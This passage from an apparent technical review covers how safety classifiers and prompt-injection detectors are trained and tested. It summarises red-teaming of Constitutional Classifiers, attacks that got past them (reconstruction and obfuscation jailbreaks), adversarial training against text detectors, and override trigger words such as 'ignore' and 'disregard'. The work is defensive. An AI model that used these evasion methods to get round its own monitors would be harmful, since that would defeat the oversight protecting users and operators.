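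To avoid extra false alarms, Peng and colleagues reset the detector's threshold to match the original refusal rate. Refusals of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, then rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and they think this partly explains why the increase was small.

The method also needs someone to notice the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could identify harmful answers after users had received them. They consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could cause serious harm. Three of them later worked on a system at the AI company Anthropic that generates attacks in advance. Its developers recommend adding rapid response to address weaknesses found after release.

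### Generating attacks from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the Anthropic system that protects the chatbot Claude. The system's training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products.

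The developers turn this list into training data in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals.
3. The developers translate and paraphrase the texts and apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
4. A language model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and writes further attacks, including very long prompts and conversations with several turns.
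5. The developers add harmless requests and answers, which they collect from contractors and not from Claude's users.

They use this data to train two detectors. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

The labels come from the categories, so nobody has to judge each text. But the labels can be wrong when the generator doesn't follow its instructions. If it refuses to write a harmful answer and the refusal stays in the data labeled as harmful, the detector learns to flag refusals. Sharma and colleagues say it is crucial to filter out refusals and off-topic answers. They also warn that poor attack samples from step 4 can make a detector worse, and recommend keeping only attacks that get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They say this advice comes from practical experience and that they haven't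 tested some of it in controlled experiments.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by this standard. The researchers think many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because long, rambling answers could score well.

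However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Such a strict detector would stop many attacks however good its training data was. Sharma and colleagues then extended the list of allowed subjects, added more kinds of alteration and recalibrated the thresholds. The table includes this improved version and the system that replaced it in 2026:

| System | Subject of the rules | Effect on ordinary traffic | Test |
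|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% refused | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks, no universal jailbreak |
| 2025 improved version | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% false alarms | Replay of attacks on the prototype |
| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 points | Automated attacks, under 5% succeeded |
| 2026 system | All four kinds of weapon | 0.05% flagged | Over 1,700 hours of human attacks, no universal jailbreak |

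The 1.74% figure is a fairer comparison with the prototype than the 0.38 points often quoted for the improved version, because the rules cover the same subjects. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The evidence of robustness is weaker for the improved version than for the prototype because no human attackers targeted the improved version. Replayed attacks that people had written for the prototype succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with safety training alone and 0.5% of the time with the prototype's two detectors. They succeeded even less often against the improved version, but people who could adapt their attacks to it might have found other weaknesses.

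The automated test used jailbreak techniques that had not been used to alter the training data. Attack success fell from 86% without detectors to less than 5% with them. This result may be slightly optimistic because Sharma and colleagues had chosen the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own collection of jailbreaks, and the test attacks came from the same collection.

### Attacks that the generated data did not cover

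Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) continued to test the two-detector design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two kinds of attack that got past it. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, and the chatbot puts them back together. Obfuscation attacks make the chatbot answer in substitute terms, so the answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request.

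The original training data included requests that try to set up a coded conversation. But a detector that reads only the answer often lacks the information to recognise the code, and more training samples can't supply it. Dinan and colleagues had faced the same problem with insults that are offensive only as replies to an earlier message.

Cunningham and colleagues solved it with a detector that reads the request and the answer together. They still generated the training data with the 2025 method and used their standard request detector for the new task without special training. Any improvement therefore came from giving the detector more of the conversation, not from better attack samples.

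Human attackers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked for more than five of them:

| System | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One detector that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger detector | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

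The rate fell by about half, but few weaknesses were found. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The similar rate in the last row makes a real improvement more likely, although that system's attackers had different questions and rewards. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

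The final 2026 system adds probes, very small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal values while it writes. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that didn't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues changed the design, the underlying models and the way the detectors run, so the low rate can't be credited to the generated training data.

Disguising a request to evade these detectors also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the successful disguises to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the plain questions correctly, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

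### Training an attacker and a detector in turn

Multiplied and rule-based attacks usually form a fixed training set. An attacking model can instead keep generating samples against the latest version of the detector. This approach is closer to the original training objective.

RADAR (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) applied this idea to machine-written text. One model paraphrases machine-written passages to get them past a detector, while the detector learns to recognise both the originals and the paraphrases. An unrelated defence for images, also called RADAR (Lapid and colleagues, 2024), trains on samples that fool both an image classifier and a separate attack detector.

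Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, developed GREATER, in which the attacking model replaces individual words instead of paraphrasing. It can see the detector's verdicts but not its parameters, so it uses a substitute model to find promising changes. Each training step works as follows:

1. A small network uses the substitute model to estimate how much each word in a machine-written text matters for detection.
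2. The attacking model shifts the embeddings of the most important words, then converts the results into real words of the same part of speech.
3. It makes these replacements one at a time and asks the detector for a verdict after each. It stops when the text passes as human or when it runs out of important words.
4. It restores every original word that it can without the detector catching the text again.
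5. The detector trains on the original and the altered text, both labelled as machine-written.

The detector's loss counts the original and the altered text equally, like a λ of 0.5 in the training objective.

The attacking model has two goals, to estimate the importance of words correctly and to make the detector choose the wrong label. Its loss is

$$0.05\,L_{\text{fool}} + 0.95\,L_{\text{importance}}$$

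so nearly all the weight is on finding the right words. The attacking model and the detector improve together, which means the detector trains on easy samples first and harder ones later.

Copying the seed's label is safer here than with toxic comments, because a machine-written text is still machine-written after a word is replaced, whereas an insult can become a compliment. The main risk is that the text becomes unreadable or changes its meaning, which would make it useless to a real attacker. Against a detector without adversarial training, GREATER's attack changed about 7% of the words and, by an automatic measure, largely preserved the meaning.

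### What alternating training protects against

Li and colleagues compared GREATER with RADAR and with detectors trained on fixed sets of edited or paraphrased text. The table shows how often a selection of test attacks succeeded:

| Test attack | No adversarial training | Fixed edits | Fixed paraphrases | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed edits | 34.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 18.8% | 8.9% |
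| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Typing errors introduced during generation | 60.1% | 61.6% | 59.7% | 41.5% | 1.1% |
| Words from other languages | 50.6% | 38.4% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 1.1% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 72.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| GREATER's own attack | 96.6% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 71.0% | 46.1% |

The fixed sets protected well against their own attack family but poorly against most others. RADAR resisted paraphrases best but still missed two fifths of the texts with typing errors. GREATER was robust to nearly every attack, including paraphrases, which it had never trained on.

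The exception is GREATER's own attack, which still succeeded 46% of the time. Training made the attack less successful and raised the average number of queries it needed from 63 to about 191. But an attacker who knows the published method would have a good chance of evading the detector.

On the attacks that both detectors faced, GREATER let through an average of 1.78%, compared with 6.20% for OUTFOX, its best rival, an advantage of 4.42 percentage points. Li and colleagues report an advantage of only 0.67 points because they use GREATER's average over every attack in the study, 5.53%, which includes six attacks that search for weaknesses by querying the detector. OUTFOX's average leaves those six out. The paper's text credits the 6.20% to RADAR, whose average on the same attacks as OUTFOX was 17.07%.

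The results also varied with the language model inside the detector. GREATER training reduced the success rate of paraphrases from 97% to 43% with ALBERT Large, and from 82% to 2% with the much bigger XLM-RoBERTa Large.

Li and colleagues also varied the maximum number of queries that the attacking model could make during training. Without adversarial training, paraphrases succeeded 70.58% of the time. Training with the lowest query limit cut this by about 60 points, to 10.80%, and training with the highest limit cut it to 3.45%. All seven attacks in this comparison succeeded less often at the highest limit than at the lowest. Longer searches also helped the malware detectors of Lucas and colleagues.

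As in the botnet experiments, these success rates don't reveal how many false alarms the detector raises, in this case on human writing.

### Alternating training with few examples

*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested GREATER and RADAR on unaltered text while developing REACT, a system for detectors with only 32 to 256 labelled training texts.

REACT's attacking model rewrites whole passages. It receives two texts as style guides, the one that a substitute detector rates most human and the one it rates most machine-written. REACT adds each rewrite to the collection from which it picks later guides. The target detector classifies each rewrite once, and the substitute detector learns to reproduce those classifications.

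REACT also rewrites human texts and labels the results as machine-written, because a machine chose the wording. The label therefore depends on who wrote the final version and not on the seed. This gives the detector far more machine-written samples than human ones, so Duan and colleagues count each rewrite's classification loss at half weight. They also add a penalty based on c, the cosine similarity between the detector's internal representations of a text and its rewrite:

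$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 0.9 - c) & \text{if both have the same label} \\ \max(0,\; c - 0.3) & \text{if their labels differ} \end{cases}$$

If the similarity is 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 for a machine-written text and its rewrite but 0.5 for a human text and its rewrite, so training pushes the human pair further apart even though both texts have the same content.

The accuracies in the next table are for unaltered text, half human-written and half machine-written, averaged over four datasets. The last column gives the difference on attacked text between REACT's attack success rate and that of the best rival on each dataset, averaged over four attacks.

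| Training texts | No adversarial training | RADAR | GREATER | REACT | REACT's advantage in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 90.9% | 6.47 points |
| 64 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 93.1% | 1.46 points |
| 128 | 90.2% | 85.5% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 4.52 points |
| 256 | 94.9% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 2.18 points |

As the number of texts rose from 32 to 128, REACT's lead over GREATER in ordinary accuracy shrank from 19 points to about 1. Its advantage under attack shrank much less, from 6.47 points to 4.52, although the result at 64 texts does not fit a steady decline. REACT's attack success rate stayed between about 9% and 11% at every size.

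GREATER's accuracy with 256 texts means it can't be flagging everything, since that would give 50% accuracy. With 32 texts, however, it seems to flag far too much. On the OUTFOX dataset of essays, its accuracy was 68.9% and its F1 score was 76.2. On a balanced test, these figures imply that it caught nearly all machine-written texts but also flagged around 60% of human ones. A detector without adversarial training was 88.2% accurate on the same data.

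More elaborate training didn't always make up for the shortage of examples. With 32 labelled texts, REACT reached 79.3% accuracy on RAID, the hardest dataset, while Fast DetectGPT reached 86.4%. Fast DetectGPT judges a text by the word probabilities of an existing language model and uses the labelled texts only to calibrate its scores.

Duan and colleagues also trained a version of REACT whose attacking model received only a general instruction to write like a human, with no texts to imitate. On RAID, this made the detector easier to fool than no adversarial training did:

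| Training | Attack success, 128 texts | Attack success, 256 texts |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 45.4% | 28.5% |
| Rewrites without example texts | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| REACT | 17.0% | 20.1% |

This supports the warning from Sharma and colleagues about poor attack samples. Rewrites made from one general instruction may share a recognisable style, and the detector may have learned to rely on that style and miss machine-written texts that lack it. Testing only on unaltered text would not have revealed the problem, because the detector trained on the weaker rewrites was slightly more accurate on RAID than the one without adversarial training.

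REACT also transferred well to text from a new source. After training on OUTFOX, it averaged 86.6% accuracy on HC3, a separate collection of human and ChatGPT answers, compared with 52.4% without adversarial training. The published comparison with RADAR is less credible. RADAR's accuracy is exactly 35.40% at all four training sizes, with no variation between repeated runs, which is very unlikely for detectors trained separately on different data.

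### Volume and variety

A generator can fill a training set with thousands of attacks that use only a few techniques. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but it is much harder to recognise when differently worded prompts use the same technique.

Sharma and colleagues tested one form of variety by changing the number of alteration methods, such as translation and paraphrasing, used to make the training data. When the training data was held at a quarter of the full set, detectors trained on samples from more methods generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. Using more training data also helped, but developers who can't use more may still benefit from making their existing samples more varied.

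More samples of the same kind can help until the detector has learned that kind of change. Peng and colleagues saw large gains from 1,000 copies because they tested on the same strategies they used in training. But Dyrmishi and colleagues saw no lasting gain from extra character-level samples when they tested on synonym attacks. Whether another thousand samples help therefore depends on which attacks the detector still misses.

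Developers have to leave a whole attack family out of training to find out whether generated samples protect against new families. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, this would mean generating copies of five strategies and testing on the sixth. If attacks from the sixth strategy succeeded as often as before, more copies of the other five would be unlikely to help.

The left-out attacks also have to be new in the part of the conversation that the detector reads. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that their answer detector did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. The unfamiliar techniques changed the requests, but this detector receives only the answers, which were not necessarily new. Some of the techniques also seemed to make the chatbot give worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

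## Benign examples and false alarms

Generated attacks enlarge only one side of the training data, so a detector may learn to flag harmless features that attacks often have.

Suppose a prompt-injection detector trains on 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign prompts, and the word "ignore" appears in 3,000 of the attacks but only 30 of the benign prompts. About 99% of the prompts containing the word are attacks, so the detector can do well by flagging the word. It will also flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a compiler warning. If the developers add 2,970 benign prompts containing "ignore", the word becomes almost useless as evidence, and the detector has to use the rest of the sentence. Researchers call such benign examples hard negatives. The altered benign texts in TaeBench+ served as hard negatives for odd spelling.

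In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) inspected a simple detector that gives each word and word pair a weight. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden" counted strongly towards an attack, but terms for overriding instructions also appeared in 22.7% of 872 benign prompts on security-related topics. The detector gave an 85% probability of attack to a request for help writing a hijack-resistant system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot). Even an untrained detector, a fixed list of suspicious phrases, flagged 22.9% of a larger set of such benign prompts while catching only 3.5% of ordinary test attacks.

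### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 benign inputs. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for each attack caught. The share of alarms that are correct is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

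Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. In this example, precision is 0.94%. Catching every attack would still leave 100 false alarms per attack, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce that to about one.

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 98.8% on a test set in which about half the prompts were attacks. They calculated that 89.3% of its alarms would be correct if one prompt in 10 were an attack, but only 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000.

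The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studied AI agents, where a single flagged tool output, such as the result of an email search, can stop a whole task. ProtectAI v2, an open prompt-injection detector, flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark. Tasks involve three or four outputs on average, so these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of them. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but also lower the true positive rate, as it did for the adversarially trained malware detectors.

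### Over-defence in prompt-injection detectors

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) use the term over-defence for flagging benign inputs because they contain words common in attacks. To measure it, they looked for words that ranked much higher in collections of attacks than in benign text. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences using the rest. The resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 benign prompts, each with one to three of these trigger words.

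Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of the NotInject prompts, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.4%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3%, but it caught only 28.3% of attacks in other test sets.

Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard. They added 435 generated attacks in formats such as emails, tables and web pages to a large collection of public examples. After training, they gave the detector every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so each entry the detector flagged exposed a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write benign prompts containing these entries, then retrained the detector from scratch.

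| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Other benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 generated attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus the attacks and 500 benign prompts | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Plus the attacks and 1,000 benign prompts | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Plus the attacks and 2,000 benign prompts | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

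The generated attacks made up less than 1% of the training data but raised false alarms on NotInject by 11 points. Adding 1,000 benign prompts more than reversed the increase. Retraining the detector also mattered, because when Li and Liu only continued training the existing one on the new data, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject. They chose 1,000 prompts because that number gave the best average result on the same test sets they used for the final comparison, so the published figures are probably slightly optimistic.

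The test also favoured this method because GPT-4o-mini had written both the NotInject prompts and the new training prompts from the same instructions. Liu later tested the detector, by then called PIGuard, on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a very different source. It flagged 29.5% of them, including a message confirming a password change.

NotInject has since become much easier to pass. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) added NotInject prompts to a detector's training data. The detector's false alarm rate on NotInject then fell from 65.2% to 0.6%, but its F1 score on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, also fell, from 77.0% to 73.0%. Some newer safety classifiers rarely flag NotInject prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none, while Granite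 flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

### Curated and external prompts

Shire and Kim tested whether hard negatives also reduce false alarms on benign prompts from another source. Their test set had 600 "curated" prompts, written for the benchmark on subjects such as security education and guardrail design. Another 872 external prompts came from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, where a filter selected prompts that mentioned topics such as security, instructions or system prompts. A second annotator checked 200 of the 1,472 labels and disagreed with the first about whether a prompt was benign in only one case.

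They fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT, on 27,093 prompts, of which 53% were attacks. They then repeated the training with 419 more curated benign prompts that used security-related language. None of the 419 appeared in the test set. The table shows averages over five training runs:

| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
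|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts flagged | 48.13% | 0.10% | 48.43% | 1.23% |
| External prompts flagged | 31.44% | 31.01% | 46.06% | 38.99% |
| All 1,472 prompts flagged | 38.25% | 18.41% | 47.02% | 23.60% |
| F1 on ordinary test prompts | 98.82% | 98.90% | 98.31% | 98.33% |
| F1 on medical, legal, financial and code inputs | 96.04% | 94.73% | 88.86% | 86.20% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on curated prompts but barely changed DeBERTa's rate on external ones. DistilBERT's external rate fell by 7 points, but this change varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The combined rate fell by half, which hides the difference between curated and external prompts. F1 scores on specialist inputs were also slightly lower, which suggests a small drawback that the ordinary test didn't reveal.

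Shire and Kim trained both detectors with 100, 200, 300 and 419 curated hard negatives and found no steady decline in the false alarm rate on external prompts. Even the largest pool was only about 1.5% of the training data, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from many thousands of examples. But 419 were enough to fix the false alarms on curated prompts, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation for the failure on external ones.

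Raising the threshold did not solve the problem either. Before the hard negatives were added, DeBERTa scored about a third of the benign test prompts at 0.9 or higher, well within the range of scores for real attacks. Even with the best threshold that kept F1 at 95% or more, it flagged an average of 22.6% of the external prompts.

Phrasing explains part of the difficulty. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of external prompts with instruction-like constructions such as "act as a…", compared with 24.7% of the others. The source also mattered, even after Shire and Kim controlled for phrasing. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. The ordinary training data included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS. GPT-4o-mini had also rewritten all the ordinary benign training prompts, while the LMSYS test prompts were in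 the users' own words, which may have made them even less familiar to the detector.

These results imply that benign training data must match the source of real benign traffic as well as its topic. Both groups of test prompts were about security, but the hard negatives helped only with prompts written in the same way. Shire and Kim didn't train on hard negatives from the external collections, so they haven't shown that matching the source would close the gap. The 31% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the filter was designed to select difficult topics. DeBERTa flagged only 1.24% of ordinary benign test prompts.

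### Matching benign examples to real traffic

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested matching benign examples more closely to attack examples. They trained probes on the internal values of six open models working as agents in AgentDojo. In the usual training data, the attack examples are moments when an agent has just read an injection, and the benign examples are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two therefore differ in conversation position and text length as well as content. A simple classifier given only those positions and lengths separated them with a ROC AUC of 0.96 to 0.98.

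Two kinds of hard negative were added. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The next table shows median false alarm rates for applications included in training. Harmless instructions are requests to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe was trained on them.

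| Benign examples added | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

The twins helped much more than an equal number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation. Training gave the attack and benign classes equal total weight, so the benefit must come from which benign examples the probe saw, not from benign examples making up more of the data.

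The improvement only partly carried over to other attack formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two formats for which the training data had no look-alikes, their final probe flagged 49% of them, compared with 11% in the format it had trained on. In applications absent from training, it raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, while a probe trained the usual way caught 95%. The final probe gave lower scores overall in new applications, which explains some of the drop in false alarms there.

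In familiar applications, the final probe could greatly reduce checking time. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and a slower system spends one second checking each flagged output, a probe trained the usual way would require about 88 hours of checking per million tool outputs at the default threshold. The final probe would require about 21 hours.

Developers also have to measure false alarms on the kind of text the detector will scan. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 66.9% of harmless outputs from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of the τ-bench ones. It also caught the most injections on both benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. Training on agent-style inputs isn't the only way to avoid false alarms, though. Both versions of Meta's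 Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% on each benchmark, and their documentation doesn't mention such training.

Matched benign examples can be easy to collect. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each benchmark task with no attacker present, which guaranteed that every output was benign. Developers can do the same with their own tools or sample real traffic. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 inputs, all labelled benign, would contain one wrong label on average, although an attacker who sends many copies of one attack could raise that number. *CAPTURE* (2025) instead used GPT-4o to write benign prompts with trigger words for particular applications, such as questions about films or stocks. These prompts match the application but not the way its users write.

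### The ratio of benign to attack examples

Attacks made up 53% of the PIDS-Bench training data and about 20% of InjecGuard's, both far above their likely share of real traffic. This mismatch is less serious than it looks. If the kinds of example stay the same, changing their ratio mainly rescales the scores:

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{\text{attacks per benign input in use}}{\text{attacks per benign input in training}}$$

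Suppose a well-calibrated detector is trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs and gives a prompt a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is an attack. If real traffic has one attack for every 9,999 benign inputs, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The same adjustment applies to every input, so their ranking doesn't change, and developers could get the same classifications by moving the threshold.

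Adding new kinds of benign examples can change how a detector ranks inputs. The first 1,000 benign prompts added to InjecGuard's training data reduced false alarms and slightly increased the share of attacks caught, and moving a threshold can't do both. The next 1,000 reduced both false alarms and the share of attacks caught, as a higher threshold would have done. Li and Liu didn't compare the detectors at the same false positive rate, so it isn't clear whether the larger set made the detector better at distinguishing attacks from benign prompts or only made it flag fewer inputs.

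These experiments don't establish a best ratio because they varied the number of hard negatives while keeping the attacks fixed, which also changed the amount and variety of benign data. Quite a small number of well-matched examples may be enough. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins from at most 139 distinct moments per model, alongside more than 17,000 other training examples.

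## Testing whether a detector has become more robust

Developers who change a detector's training data need to know whether it now resists attackers better or only does better on one set of samples. There are four main tests, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to pass:

| Test | What a pass shows | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from an attack family used in training | The detector learned the family and didn't just memorise the training samples | Any other kind of change |
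| An attack family left out of training | Some of what the detector learned carries over to that family | Families that differ more from the training data, and attackers who adapt |
| Attacks rebuilt against the retrained detector | An attacker with a stated amount of time and access rarely succeeds | Attackers with more time, better methods or more knowledge |
| Real traffic collected after training | The detector copes with what attackers and ordinary users currently send | Attacks that reviewers never found, and attacks that nobody has tried yet |

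A detector can also pass the test without having become more robust. It may flag more inputs of every kind, the test may contain near-copies of the detector's training samples, or some samples labeled as attacks may not be attacks.

### Flagging more of everything

Suppose developers compare a detector before and after adversarial training, using the default threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Threshold | Benign inputs flagged | Attacks caught |
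|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 1% | 70% |
| After training | 0.5 | 5% | 88% |
| After training | 0.8 | 1% | 66% |

At the default threshold, training seems to have raised the true positive rate by 18 points, but it also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. If the developers raise the new detector's threshold until both versions flag 1% of benign inputs, the new detector's true positive rate is 4 points lower than the old one's. Training mostly raised all the scores, and the developers could have had much the same effect by lowering the old detector's threshold.

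*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports several cases where a high detection rate came with a high false positive rate. A prompt-injection detector released by Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign inputs. A language model told to judge each prompt as a security analyst caught 93% of indirect injections and flagged 18.9% of benign prompts, while a probe caught 68.2% and flagged 3.4%. With different instructions, the same language model flagged 3.5% of benign prompts but caught 46% of the injections, so the probe was better at a similar false positive rate.

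Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, set their detector's threshold to match each competitor's published false positive rate before comparing the two. The comparison is fair only if both rates come from similar benign inputs. Liu set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the same benign outputs used in the test. Liu points out that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

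### Near-copies and invalid samples

Suppose a test contains 1,000 attack samples, and 400 of them are near-copies of training samples. If the detector catches 98% of the near-copies and 60% of the rest, its overall rate is about 75%, or 15 points higher than its rate on new attacks. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) warns that near-copies leak information from one part of the data to another and make results look more precise than they are. Its remedy is to group related prompts and hold out whole groups.

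Copies of benign inputs can hide false alarms in the same way. Fomin checked 18 public datasets for overlap and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and that all of the duplicates were benign.

Checking whether a benchmark's attack text appears in a detector's training data isn't enough to predict how well the detector will do on that benchmark. PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) caught 95.1% of injections in the BIPIA benchmark at a 1% false positive rate but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the outputs of customer-service tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Only nine instructions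 were new, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that training on an instruction helped once the surrounding text changed.

Invalid samples can make a detector seem more robust when it isn't. In the malware example at the start, the attacker altered 200 files and 150 of them evaded the detector, but 50 of those no longer ran. Suppose the developers retrain the detector and it learns to flag the 50 broken files. The attack's raw success rate falls from 75% to 50%, but the 100 working files still evade detection, so its success rate among valid samples stays at 67%.

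To guard against this, Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, first dropped BIPIA instructions that a detector is arguably right to pass, such as requests to recommend a book. Biswas then checked which of the remaining injections two small language models followed, subtracting the rate at which the models behaved the same way without an injection. The three detectors Biswas tested missed most of the injections that worked. With each detector's threshold fixed to flag 1% of one set of benign prompts, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across attack sets.

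### Leaving out a whole family

Fomin trained probes on the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B, using 105,000 prompts from the 18 datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, the ROC AUC was 0.997. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the average ROC AUC was 0.912. Some datasets had much larger drops. On one, where half the prompts were attacks, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, although the two figures come from different samples of that dataset.

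This is probably because many datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts. A detector can then do well by recognising the source, for example by learning that anything formatted like an office email is benign. The sources are easy to tell apart, since a classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But Fomin couldn't show that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, and removing the shortcuts identified in a related detector hardly changed that detector's results.

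When one dataset is left out of training, the remaining data may still contain examples from the same family. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of the requests in one when the other was still in the training data, but only 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than leaving out single datasets. Developers therefore have to check what remains in the training data before they call a family new.

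### Twelve jailbreak families at usable thresholds

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a chatbot's internal activations or gradients, running each on four open chatbots against twelve attack families. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so the test measured coverage of known attacks. The benign prompts came from Dolly, a set of curated instructions; ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real users; and OR-Bench, whose benign prompts are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

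One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. The table shows how its results on the chatbot Llama-2 depend on where the threshold comes from:

| Prompts used to set the threshold | Intended false positive rate | ToxicChat prompts flagged | Attacks caught, average of 12 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
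| ToxicChat | 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |

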